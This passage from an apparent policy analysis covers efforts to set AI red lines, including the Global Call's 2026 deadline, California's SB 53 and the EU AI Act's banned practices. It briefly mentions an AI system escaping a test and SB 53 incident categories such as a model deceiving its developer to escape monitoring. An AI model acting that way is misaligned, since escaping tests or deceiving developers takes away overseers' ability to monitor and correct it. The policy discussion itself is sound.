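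Assessments may still have influenced how governments describe AI risks. At a meeting Brookings helped organise in July, participants thought that international forums were converging on the same issues partly because of the AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's report. They also said that the AI Safety Report's three categories (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. The participants spoke anonymously, so their claims are hard to check, but shared categories are a plausible effect of a widely read report. Such categories would also help officials see an AI system's escape from a test as an example of a known danger rather than an odd computer fault.

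The influence of AI assessments on government policy is almost impossible to measure. No one can know what governments would have done in 2026 without them, and the breach, the executives' warnings and the UN Panel's first findings all came within three months, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### The end-2026 deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines sets a deadline for an agreement to be already operational. But even if all the possible steps in the organisers' FAQ had succeeded, governments would only have been starting to negotiate a treaty by then.

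| Step the organisers suggested | What happened |
|---|---|
| The UN Panel publishes a brief on clear and verifiable red lines | Its first two briefs covered the Hugging Face incident and AI capacity |
| Governments endorse initial red lines at the Delhi summit | They endorsed a voluntary declaration without any |
| The Geneva Dialogue defines red lines and lists them in an outcome document | The co-chairs published a summary without prohibitions |
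| By the end of 2026, a UN resolution invites negotiations or a group of ministers launches them | Neither had happened by 5 December 2026 |

The organisers wanted the Panel's brief to state a "scientific consensus on technically clear and verifiable red lines", with help from the OECD. Panel members cannot propose red lines because their mandate forbids them from recommending policy. But they could describe which dangerous abilities testers can measure reliably, how large the errors are, and how an inspector might detect a breach. Governments could then choose the red lines.

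The members have not ruled out such a brief. According to Brookings, in the summer they planned to cover the environment, child safety and how well existing rules work. They then published briefs on two other subjects, so their plans evidently can change.

Some of the campaign's supporters had foreseen the difficulties. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a private meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries, held in London in December 2025. On loss of control, the experts noted that AI already helps to improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. They expected governments and companies to claim national security exemptions, and thought a universal red line on loss of control would require coordination between the United States and China, which was hard to achieve.

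Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that on 9 November governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. The next Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline, and the Dialogue may not continue after New York, because the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session.

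### From the California report to SB 53

California provides the clearest example of an expert report influencing an AI law. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a working group of academics for advice, and they published their final report in June 2025. The following month, State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded another bill, SB 53, to follow many of their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. In the law's opening findings, legislators credit the working group with recommending "sound principles" for AI policy.

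SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model covered by the bill if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. SB 53 has no such rule. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. A developer that discovers an alarming ability in its model may still release it if the developer follows its published framework and makes the required disclosures.

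Participants in the July meeting said the law's rules on incident reporting draw on both the California report and the AI Safety Report. Two of the four kinds of incident are close to subjects in the AI Safety Report: a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

Legislators also set thresholds that are not in the assessments, a political decision like setting a speed limit. They defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

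The California report therefore changed policy but did not help the case for a ban. The law follows the report's advice to collect more evidence. Wiener also had a political reason to write a milder bill, since Newsom had already vetoed the tougher one and Wiener needed his signature. New York reached a similar result without commissioning a report. Its legislature passed a bill that would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to the Californian law.

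Wiener also signed the Global Call. Supporters of red lines can see SB 53 as a first step, because incident reports might one day provide the evidence for a prohibition. But the law does not specify what evidence would be enough.

### What the European Union banned, and why

The European Union has gone further than California. Under Article 5 of its AI Act, eight practices have been illegal since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

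| Banned practice (simplified) | In the Commission's 2021 proposal? |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm | Yes |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Partly |
| Social scoring | Yes, for public authorities |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | Yes |
| Predicting crimes by individuals from profiling alone | No |
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping | No |
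| Inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons | No |
| Using biometric data to infer traits such as race or sexual orientation | No |

The EU adopted the law containing these prohibitions in the spring of 2024, before the AI Safety Report or the UN Panel's work existed in full, so the prohibitions cannot have been based on either. Legislators justified them mainly by values, writing that such practices contradict human dignity, equality and fundamental rights. Between the proposal and the final law, European data protection authorities and civil society groups pressed for more prohibitions. They could point to existing products. The American company Clearview AI, for example, had already collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet.

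Expert advice played a part in one of the bans. In 2019, a group of 52 experts appointed by the Commission recommended a ban on AI that scores individuals on a mass scale. The group's published ethics guidelines refer to "critical concerns" rather than "red lines", the term campaigners favour. One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, wrote that he had worked on a list of "red lines" for the guidelines and that members from industry had the phrase removed.

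All eight EU bans concern uses of AI rather than its abilities. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU instead requires developers to test the models, report incidents and reduce risks. It identifies these models partly by whether their training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold developers may cross if they accept these duties.

Legislators justified one ban partly by citing "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions. A large 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues had found that people do not reliably express the same emotion with the same facial expression. A scowl can mean anger or concentration, so an employer who relied on the software might mistake a concentrating worker for an angry one and punish them.

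This doubt was about the technology's benefits, whereas most hedges in the AI assessments are about dangers. Society loses little by banning a product that may not work. Campaigners can't use the same argument against superintelligence, because they fear it on the expectation that it will work. EU legislators also cited the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and pupils, which would still be a reason for the ban if software could read emotions accurately.
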